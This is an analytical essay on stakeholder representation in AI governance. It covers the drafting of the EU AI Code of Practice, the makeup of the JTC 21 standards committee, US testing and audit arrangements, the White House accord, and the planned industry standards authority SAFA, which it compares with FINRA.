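The chairs wrote the code themselves. They published a first draft in November 2024, received 354 written comments on it, and published a second draft on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The AI Act required the code by 2 May, but the final version came out on 10 July.

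The participants could therefore give their views but not vote, so a union or a writers' association couldn't block a clause. The code needed approval from the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. Because the code is voluntary, each developer could still reject it by refusing to sign.

### Separate workshops for developers

From October 2024 the chairs also held workshops that only developers could attend. The Commission justified this by saying that developers were the code's "main addressees". It said everyone else could comment in the working groups or in writing within two weeks, and in its call for participants it promised them minutes of the workshops.

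In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected to developers' privileged access. Their investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on interviews with participants and on companies' lobbying papers. It counts 15 US companies on the list for the developers' workshops, nearly half of the total, and about 350 other organisations that had no access. Google had complained to the Commission in January that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers. Both complaints could be correct, because a smaller group gets more speaking time per member. If everyone spoke equally, 30 developers in a two-hour workshop would get four minutes each, while 350 other organisations in a two-hour general meeting would get about 20 seconds each.

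No one disputes that the workshops took place, but the evidence about what happened elsewhere comes mainly from participants. They told the investigators that they couldn't unmute themselves in meetings and had to submit questions in advance. Others then voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. The deadline to request a speaking slot sometimes passed before participants had seen the document under discussion. Several sources said they never received the promised minutes. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

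The Commission's page on the second draft gives a more favourable account, in which participants gave spoken feedback, asked the chairs questions and answered polls. The two accounts could both be true if a few people spoke in slots they had booked and the rest typed. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council says she asked for a list of the individual participants, did not get one, and wrote down names from the screen to look for allies. Developers knew who their allies were because they met in the workshops.

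The campaigners complained separately about the consultants who helped the AI Office organise the drafting. The two groups took this complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of the consultancies had won a Microsoft partner award, and another belonged to Accenture, which works with Amazon and Google. According to the investigation's sources, the consultants collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. They could therefore have filtered what reached the chairs, but the campaigners don't show that the consultants favoured anyone.

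### What happened to fundamental rights

The drafts are public, and they show a change that mattered to civil society. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risks", and the code had to list those risks. The second draft divided them into two tiers. Developers would have to assess and reduce the risks in the first tier, such as a loss of human control over AI, but would only have to consider those in the second.

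In the third draft, the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the first tier of risks to the second, alongside other threats to fundamental rights. Developers would now need to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The chairs also softened the copyright rules. For example, developers would no longer have to check whether other people's datasets respected copyright, but only make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

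The final code names fundamental rights as one of five broad areas of risk, but its list of specified systemic risks, which developers must always address, has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this a compromise and notes that the list covers fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation.

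### Did access cause the change?

Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for the change on discrimination that appeared in the third draft. This is the campaigners' best evidence, since it ties a specific request to a specific edit. But it is weak evidence that the workshops were responsible, because the two companies made the request in papers they sent to member states' governments, which they could have done without any workshops.

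The investigation also focuses on requests that succeeded. If the two companies asked for 40 changes and got eight, the eight would look impressive on their own, but a 20% success rate might be no better than a human rights group's. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. A nonprofit participant told the investigators that companies had resisted outside evaluation of their models, but the final code still asks developers of the riskiest models to arrange it, with some exceptions.

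At least three other explanations could account for the change on discrimination, one of them legal. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and much weaker software can also discriminate. An independent chair could have found that argument persuasive regardless of who made it. However, the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so it didn't require the chairs to move discrimination out of the first tier.

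A second explanation is political. In early 2025 the Commission was promising to cut regulation, the Trump administration was threatening tariffs, and the US mission to the EU sent a letter calling the code burdensome. A third is that developers could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and a civil society participant feared that the code would be "a joke" if the developers refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission could also have written binding rules itself if the code had failed, but that prospect would have worried developers less once the Commission was promising to cut regulation.

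The threat to walk away explains the change at least as well as access does. It also explains why the chairs might have yielded to companies that had no vote. Access probably helped too, because a company that knows the chairs' concerns can ask for changes they are likely to accept. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that a few leading US companies again had privileged access near the end of drafting. Minutes of the workshops could help settle the matter, as could comparing similar requests from companies that did and didn't attend.

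Negotiators, including those outside the companies, also disagreed about whether the code should concentrate on extreme dangers, such as losing control of AI, or give equal attention to harms like discrimination. The final list largely suits people who worry most about extreme dangers, many of whom work in nonprofits and universities. A count of "civil society" seats would combine them with the groups that unsuccessfully sought equal attention for other harms.

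The losing groups had to decide whether to stay. Reporters Without Borders walked out. One participant who remained said that staying lent the process legitimacy, but that leaving might have allowed the minimum requirements to fall further.

### Who has overseen the code since

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. At its fourth meeting, in July 2026, the taskforce discussed safety measures and copyright. Nearly 1,000 people took part in writing the code, but only developers sign it, so civil society organisations and copyright holders can't join the taskforce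 by signing.

The taskforce's interpretations could matter a lot because the Commission said in 2025 that it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. If the code doesn't require a developer to check for discrimination, officials may be less likely to ask about it. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign the new version. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so they will have the same bargaining power at each review.

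On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data summaries that copyright holders had wanted. If a company's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the company's model.

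Outsiders can reach the office through channels it has opened for complaints and whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent scientists supports its enforcement work, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* in The Brussels Times. The EU's Advisory Forum, which can only advise, elected two co-chairs in November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that one represents non-commercial members and comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, while the other represents commercial members and comes from a Portuguese AI company.

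### Counting the members of the standards committee

The second European body is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Once the Commission approves its standards, many companies are likely to treat them as law, because following them is the easiest way to show compliance with the AI Act.

No public list shows whom the members work for. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they belonged to the committee, or whom others named as members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports 143 of them:

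| Affiliation | Members found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The Commission told the campaigners that the committee had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, the search missed 57, and the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 68% for companies and consultancies and from 7% to 35% for civil society. The search may well overstate the share of consultants, because a consultant who sells advice on AI rules has more reason than an official to list the committee on her profile. The campaigners, however, see no reason to suspect a bias in who advertises their membership.

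The committee's own survey had a different result. In March 2025 a group within JTC 21 that works on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. According to the Commission's 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The detailed results are on a platform the public can't access.

Much of the disagreement may stem from how consultants are classified. In the campaigners' figures, 65 people, or 45%, come from outside companies and consultancies. If all 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, that share would have been 62%. A consultant may work for a technology company one month and a hospital the next, so neither label is obviously correct, and a useful list would name each consultant's clients.

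The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 after Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the secrecy. The Commission replied that disclosing working documents would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests, and that strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the industry experts the committee needs. In April 2026 the Ombudsman wrote that the lack of public access to minutes and to the committee's composition still needed attention, according to its *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The inquiry was still open that June.

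### Votes, money and time

Experts negotiate the drafts in working groups, but national standards organisations vote on them after consulting their own committees, so even a complete list of experts would not show who decides. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that business held 56% of the places on the French committee, 50% on the British and 58% on the Dutch. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A multinational can join the national committee in every country where it has an office, whereas a small firm usually belongs to only one.

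An expert with long experience of AI standards described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points in a meeting, and later learning that they all had the same manager. A former employee of BEUC, a consumer organisation, remembered experts from different countries defending comments by colleagues from the same company. If this is common, a chair who looks for agreement between countries could mistake one company's position for a European consensus.

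EU law tries to correct the imbalance. A 2012 regulation requires the standards organisations to encourage small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers to take part, and the EU pays for one organisation to represent each. On average, they receive the following amounts each year for all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average annual grant |
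|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1,650,000 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1,370,000 |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These organisations can speak in meetings but can't vote on the standards. If a full-time expert costs €100,000 a year, including travel, the grant to ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, would pay for fewer than four people to cover every subject from machinery to AI. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four Microsoft employees on JTC 21 alone.

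The Commission says EU grants offset most of the costs these organisations bear, but accepts that long procedures still make it hard for them to take part. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described collecting her members' comments and attending the meetings as a full-time job. An expert from a nonprofit said it took nine months just to get access to documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) similarly found that most of the experts consulted saw prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, including the time required.

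Still, some of the funded organisations lead groups. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, and ETUC has chaired the inclusiveness group since it began in 2023. The leader of a working group judges when its members have reached consensus, which can matter more than a vote on the finished text.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on their badly delayed AI standards. They asked for small groups of already active experts to finish six drafts before showing them to the full working groups for final comments. They also allowed a standard to skip its last formal vote if the national organisations had approved it at an earlier stage. Some experts objected, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and the committee's chair drew up a plan to address their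 concerns. Delay hurts poorer members, but these changes may hurt them too, because organisations that can't keep someone constantly active are less likely to get into the small groups.

### When companies lost an argument

The large technology companies lost one dispute in JTC 21. They wanted the committee to adopt an existing international standard for managing AI, which a Microsoft employee had edited. The standard treated risk mainly as risk to the organisation using it, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert on the committee said the international definition would have allowed a company to weigh those rights against its profits.

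The experts argued about the international standard for more than a year, then agreed to review it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission separately judged it unsuitable for the relevant part of the Act. In October 2025 the working group agreed unanimously on a European draft.

The companies had more people and had written the starting text, but their opponents could point out that the text didn't satisfy the law and that the Commission could reject the resulting standard. That power probably helped the opponents more than extra seats would have. It might not help in a dispute over how much bias is acceptable, for example, because the Act sets no figure that a critic could cite.

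### The American consortium

In February 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute, then a new part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, launched a consortium to help it write guidance on testing AI and managing its risks. More than 200 organisations joined at first, and membership later passed 280. Members included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, universities, banks, civil rights groups and a technology institute belonging to the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation.

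The American institute published its members' names, so outsiders know more about its membership than about JTC 21's. But its list counts organisations, while the campaigners' list for JTC 21 counts people. Under the institute's method, Microsoft's four experts on JTC 21 would count as one member, the same as a charity that sends a volunteer once a year. Percentages from the two lists aren't comparable unless both are counted the same way.

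The consortium also played little part in the institute's access to unreleased models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed separate agreements that let government staff test their models before and after release. The union institute could comment on testing guidance but had no part in those agreements.

Wired reported in March 2025 that the institute had sent the consortium's members a revised research agreement. It omitted earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and its new priorities included reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The membership list would not have shown this change of direction, since a civil rights group that had joined to work on fairness might keep its seat even if the subject was no longer on the agenda.

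### Red lines in 2019

The argument over which risks the EU's code should cover has a precedent. In June 2018, the Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to an expert group on AI to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning researcher at the retailer Zalando, worked on a list of "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Candidates included lethal autonomous weapons and governments' scoring of citizens.

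The April 2019 guidelines describe these uses as "critical concerns" and contain no red lines. The group had already used the term "critical concerns" in a December 2018 draft for public comment, where it acknowledged that its members disagreed about the section.

The drafts don't show who wanted the change. That April, Metzinger wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the chair, a former president of Nokia, asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed, and that industry representatives and others who wanted a positive message insisted on dropping "red lines". He called the outcome "ethics washing". He had spent months on the list and lost the argument over it, so his account needs support from other members, but it is consistent with the public drafts.

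Two months later the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals by AI, and the AI Act now prohibits social scoring. A proposal that fails in one document can therefore succeed in a later one. But campaigners and members of the European Parliament also pressed for the ban, so this doesn't prove that the expert group's members caused it.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with other groups. They promised that its board would have equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members. By 2020 it had about 100 member organisations, more than half of them nonprofits, so civil society was well represented among its members.

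Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had also held a seat on the EU expert group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. In its public letter, it said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had found no sign that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. It also said it wanted a ban on facial recognition that allows mass surveillance. This is the account of one member that had already decided what it wanted, and most of the nonprofits stayed. But its complaint was about civil society's influence, which a majority of the members doesn't guarantee.

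The Partnership came closest to release review in October 2023, when it published guidance on how developers should deploy foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. The recommended safeguards depend on how capable a model is and how the developer plans to release it. The Partnership advised developers of the most advanced models to start with staged release and restricted access, and to consider releasing a model openly only once they were confident they could manage the risks.

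A working group of developers, academics and civil society organisations helped write the guidance, and the Partnership invited public comments. The guidance could influence companies only if they chose to follow it. A developer that later restricted access to a model might have done so because of the guidance, or because it preferred to sell access rather than give the model away.

The Partnership has since turned to newer subjects, including how to detect failures in AI agents as the agents work, but in 2026 it is still an adviser. Google, one of the Partnership's founders, is planning a separate standards authority with OpenAI and Anthropic.

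## Case reports from bodies that review frontier models

Codes and standards apply to many models, but someone still has to decide whether a particular model is ready for release. In the United States the developer usually makes that decision, sometimes with a committee, tester or auditor observing. The table compares eight such arrangements as of early November 2026. Its last column lists groups with no designated place in each arrangement, although individual members may share those groups' concerns.

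| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Who pays | Access to models | Power over release | Absent parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI | Can ask the company for information | Can halt a release | Users, workers, outsiders harmed by a model |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A few trustees who own no Anthropic shares | The existing trustees | Anthropic | Indirect, through directors | None directly, but it elects directors | Users, workers, outsiders harmed by a model |
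| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers | The member companies | The member companies | None of its own | None | Everyone except large developers |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Staff of evaluation organisations | The developer | Varies | Like an employee's, by promise | None | Users, workers, outsiders harmed by a model |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | Each company | Probably the company | Enough to assess its controls | None | Users, workers, outsiders harmed by a model |
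| Board committees under the accord | Independent directors | Each company's board | The company | Reports from staff and auditors | Must see that problems get fixed | Users, workers, outsiders harmed by a model |
| US testing centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | Government staff | Department of Commerce | The government, $10 million a year | Unreleased models, by agreement | None | Civil society, unions, the public |
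| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so far | Probably industry | Undecided | Not announced | Meta and open-model developers at first, and perhaps the public |

None of the seven existing arrangements is a multi-stakeholder body, because each draws its members from a single category, such as directors, developers or officials. A patients' association, for example, has no seat from which to make its argument. A fairer chair, a different voting rule or money for research might help weaker members who are sidelined in a mixed body, but somebody first has to create such a body or open an existing one to outsiders.

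### Committees inside the companies

Of the bodies in the table, OpenAI's committee has the most direct power, and its chair has testified that it twice asked for a delay. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September over safety concerns. This is the clearest sign yet of the committee's influence if the committee prompted the decision, but if managers had already decided to cancel, the committee had nothing left to halt. Either way, a user who feared the release could only hope that a director shared that concern.

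Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company indirectly, through the board. Anthropic set it up in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares with the power to elect directors, eventually a majority. The company chose the first trustees, who now choose their own successors. Trustees have included the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, but they serve as individuals and don't represent anyone.

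The trustees could stop a release only through directors who agreed with them and were willing to overrule the managers. If the trust had elected three of five directors and one of them sided with the other two, the release would go ahead by three votes to two. The trustees could replace that director later, but by then the model would be in use. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The trust probably has more influence over who runs Anthropic, and so over its general policy, than over any one model.

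In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outside advisers who were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition. They included academics, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, citing her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

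The employees had no seat on the council but had enough influence to end it, although they had asked Google to change its membership, not dissolve it. Google had picked every member, so no outside group had chosen James or could nominate a replacement. The petitioners thought her appointment showed disregard for people who had no seat, while her defenders thought a conservative had been driven out for her views. The council might have survived the dispute if its members had come from organisations that could replace their own delegates.

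### Evaluators on the premises

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access so they could verify a company's safety measures. Both Anthropic and OpenAI then said they would embed evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83*. This could be a big improvement on reading a company's summary of its own tests, because evaluators could check the evidence themselves.

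Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault just before a launch. She can tell the company, but if it disagrees and her contract forbids her to publish, nobody outside will know. If she objects too much, the company can choose someone else next year. A fixed term, payment in advance and a right to publish would each make it safer for her to object.

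Being treated like an employee may not offer much protection either. In October, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). If their account is right, they had access to the models but could not safely speak about them.

### The White House accord

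On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir came to the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

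The text is 308 words long and has no legal force. Each company pledges to monitor its models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. It also pledges to have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure staff fix any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

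Each company can therefore pick its own auditor. The most worrying choice would be an auditor with only one AI client, as with drug advisers who have ties to only one company.

The auditor also checks only whether the controls operate "as intended", so even an honest audit can leave out the interests of people who had no say in setting the target. Suppose a company intends its filter to block 95% of requests for help with attacking hospital computers, and the auditor finds that it does. The auditor would report that the filter works as intended. A hospital might have asked for 99.9%, but the company did not invite any hospitals to help choose the target.

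The accord's most consequential promise may be that its signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, governments might later write these steps into law. If they do, the companies at those meetings will have drafted much of the law before a legislature holds a hearing. The accord does not give unions, consumers or smaller developers a place at the meetings.

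Some outsiders can also challenge AI companies under competition law. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for regulation. But competition law protects rivals and customers from collusion, so a union that thinks the companies are releasing models too quickly can't use it to slow them down.

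David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" and noted that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart. The administration hasn't explained how it will check that companies keep their promises. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he hasn't named any members or described how it would work.

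### The government's testers

CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, recently became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing, but consumers and workers have no equivalent contact.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more access to frontier models than almost any other outside body. When it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI said that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do if misused. Experts from other government agencies can take part in the evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to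 let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI now has early access to models from five major developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had earlier agreements.

Reviewers' access to frontier models has not given them power over releases. In June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for up to 30 days of government access before a wider release. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify.

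CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finalised a framework for this testing in August but still had not published it by September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were at the White House meeting on the framework that month. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes smaller laboratories as unhappy about the secrecy. They have reason to be, because larger competitors that were at the meeting can plan for rules that small developers haven't seen.

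The centre also has a small budget and unstable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. His replacement left within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. The administration planned to move three senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

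By August the centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It still publishes some material, and NIST lists guidance under the centre's new name on handling incidents during training and testing. But the missing reports were the most useful ones for people without a seat. A consumer group with no access to the laboratory could quote a published test result to a journalist or a senator. Without those results, it has to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose.

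### From a forum to an authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to promote safety research and develop best practices, as Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported. To join, an organisation had to develop and deploy frontier models, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum can consult academics and civil society but can't admit them as members, so it is closer to a trade association with a safety mission than to a multi-stakeholder body.

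Three of the Forum's four founders now want a stronger body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). News outlets had reported no launch by early November.

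The companies had first wanted a public agency involved. Thomas (2026) says that he proposed a federally supervised body in April, that Google published its own version in June and that Hassabis followed with his essay in July. The White House considered the idea and drafted an executive order, but Stan reports that it didn't win enough support inside the administration.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language article that relays The Information's reporting, cites unnamed sources who said that the process stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The sources said that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry first. If they are right, Meta and Nvidia greatly influenced the group's design from outside it by helping to remove the public supervisor.

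### Who would run it, and what it would do

The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's safety committee.

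The slate is unsettled, as the working group had not yet approached some of these people and some may no longer be in contention. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese report, says the companies have approached Krishnan about the top job. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before joining the White House.

The list has plenty of technical knowledge and some political balance, with officials from Republican and Democratic administrations. Nobody on it is known mainly for representing workers, consumers or patients, though an officer doesn't have to represent anyone, and a good chair could create seats for such groups. The advisers might also have conflicts of interest. Christiano already sits on OpenAI's committee and advises the government centre, so in a third role he would help set the standards that two other bodies apply.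 If Barnes stayed at METR, she would be advising on how to accredit organisations like her own.

SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices and set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members think the government's centre lacks the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want SAFA to add to those resources, but nobody has settled how SAFA and the centre would divide the work.

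SAFA would therefore help determine who is heard later, through choices that a list of its board members would not show. When setting auditors' qualifications, for example, it could require experience inside a frontier developer, which would favour former employees of SAFA's founders. It could also recognise experience in hospital security or labour inspection.

### Meta and the open-model developers

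SAFA would also decide which models need evaluation. The planners expect it to initially leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. SAFA's standards could cover their models later if those models became capable enough. SAFA has not settled who can become a member.

Whether the threshold rises with the frontier could matter more than where it is first set. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that open models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. Suppose SAFA opens in January 2027 and sets its threshold at the level of the best closed model at the time. If the threshold stays there and the gap stays the same, open models will cross it in May, and their developers will face rules they had no part in writing. If the threshold rises with the frontier, open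 models may never cross it. Their developers would avoid the rules, but nobody would evaluate open models as dangerous as the closed ones SAFA had tested four months earlier.

Some rules would also favor one kind of developer. For example, a rule requiring developers to watch for misuse and cut off customers would in effect ban open models, because developers can do neither once they have published a model for download. Companies that run their models on their own computers can do both. The rule may be justified on safety grounds, since nobody can recall a dangerous open model. But competitors that sell access to closed models would benefit whether or not it is justified, and open-model developers should be able to contest it before SAFA adopts it.

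Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Like everyone else in this dispute, Gomez has a commercial interest. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere, but that the companies also face cheaper rivals and have little to protect them from competition.

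The US Supreme Court has ruled on a fight between rivals inside a standards body. In 1980 a maker of plastic electrical conduit asked the National Fire Protection Association to allow its product in the model code that many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court held that a steel company could be liable under antitrust law for packing the vote. An open-model developer shut out by its competitors might bring a similar claim, although a lawsuit takes years and SAFA could point to real safety reasons for its rules.

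### What a supervisor adds

The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes that FINRA is funded by its members' fees and falls under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency. FINRA derives its authority from the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

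The SEC's role gives people outside FINRA a say in its rules and a way to challenge its penalties. When FINRA proposes a rule, the SEC generally publishes it, invites comments from anyone and decides whether to approve it. A broker penalized by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Firms that deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, so they can't resign to escape a penalty, as companies in the palm oil roundtable have done. Members of the public hold more seats on FINRA's board than the industry does, and an investor with a complaint against a broker can take it to arbitration.

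SAFA's founders have announced none of this and have not described its enforcement powers. A developer that refused to join could presumably keep releasing models. Even without a federal supervisor, SAFA could keep the board seats for outsiders in Hassabis's July plan, but its founders would be free to remove those seats later.

FINRA also shows that a formal right to complain, even under a public supervisor, can be of less use to outsiders who lack information. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, studied disputes between investors and brokers. The parties choose arbitrators by striking names from a list, and brokerages know the arbitrators' records much better than their customers do. Arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 40% more likely to be selected.

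One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the exercise and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation. SAFA could prove this scepticism wrong fairly quickly, but its first standards would have to require something that at least one founder was not already doing.

### What the laws offer

Legislatures can give outsiders rights that a company can't withdraw. California's SB 813 does little of this. It guarantees experts and industry engineers places in its working groups on auditing, but lets the state choose whether to consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations. These organisations can therefore be left out of an otherwise mixed process, which a small amendment could fix by giving them seats. Anyone harmed by a model can still sue the developer.

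The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would require auditors to enrol with the state and would let any member of the public report an auditor's misconduct. The procedure would cover complaints about auditors but not about releases, so a hospital could report an auditor for inventing test results but couldn't argue that an honestly audited model was too dangerous.

The main provision of Illinois's SB 315 would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits, which California leaves optional. The requirement matters because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. It still wouldn't give affected parties a seat, since auditors check a company against a stated standard that somebody else has to set.

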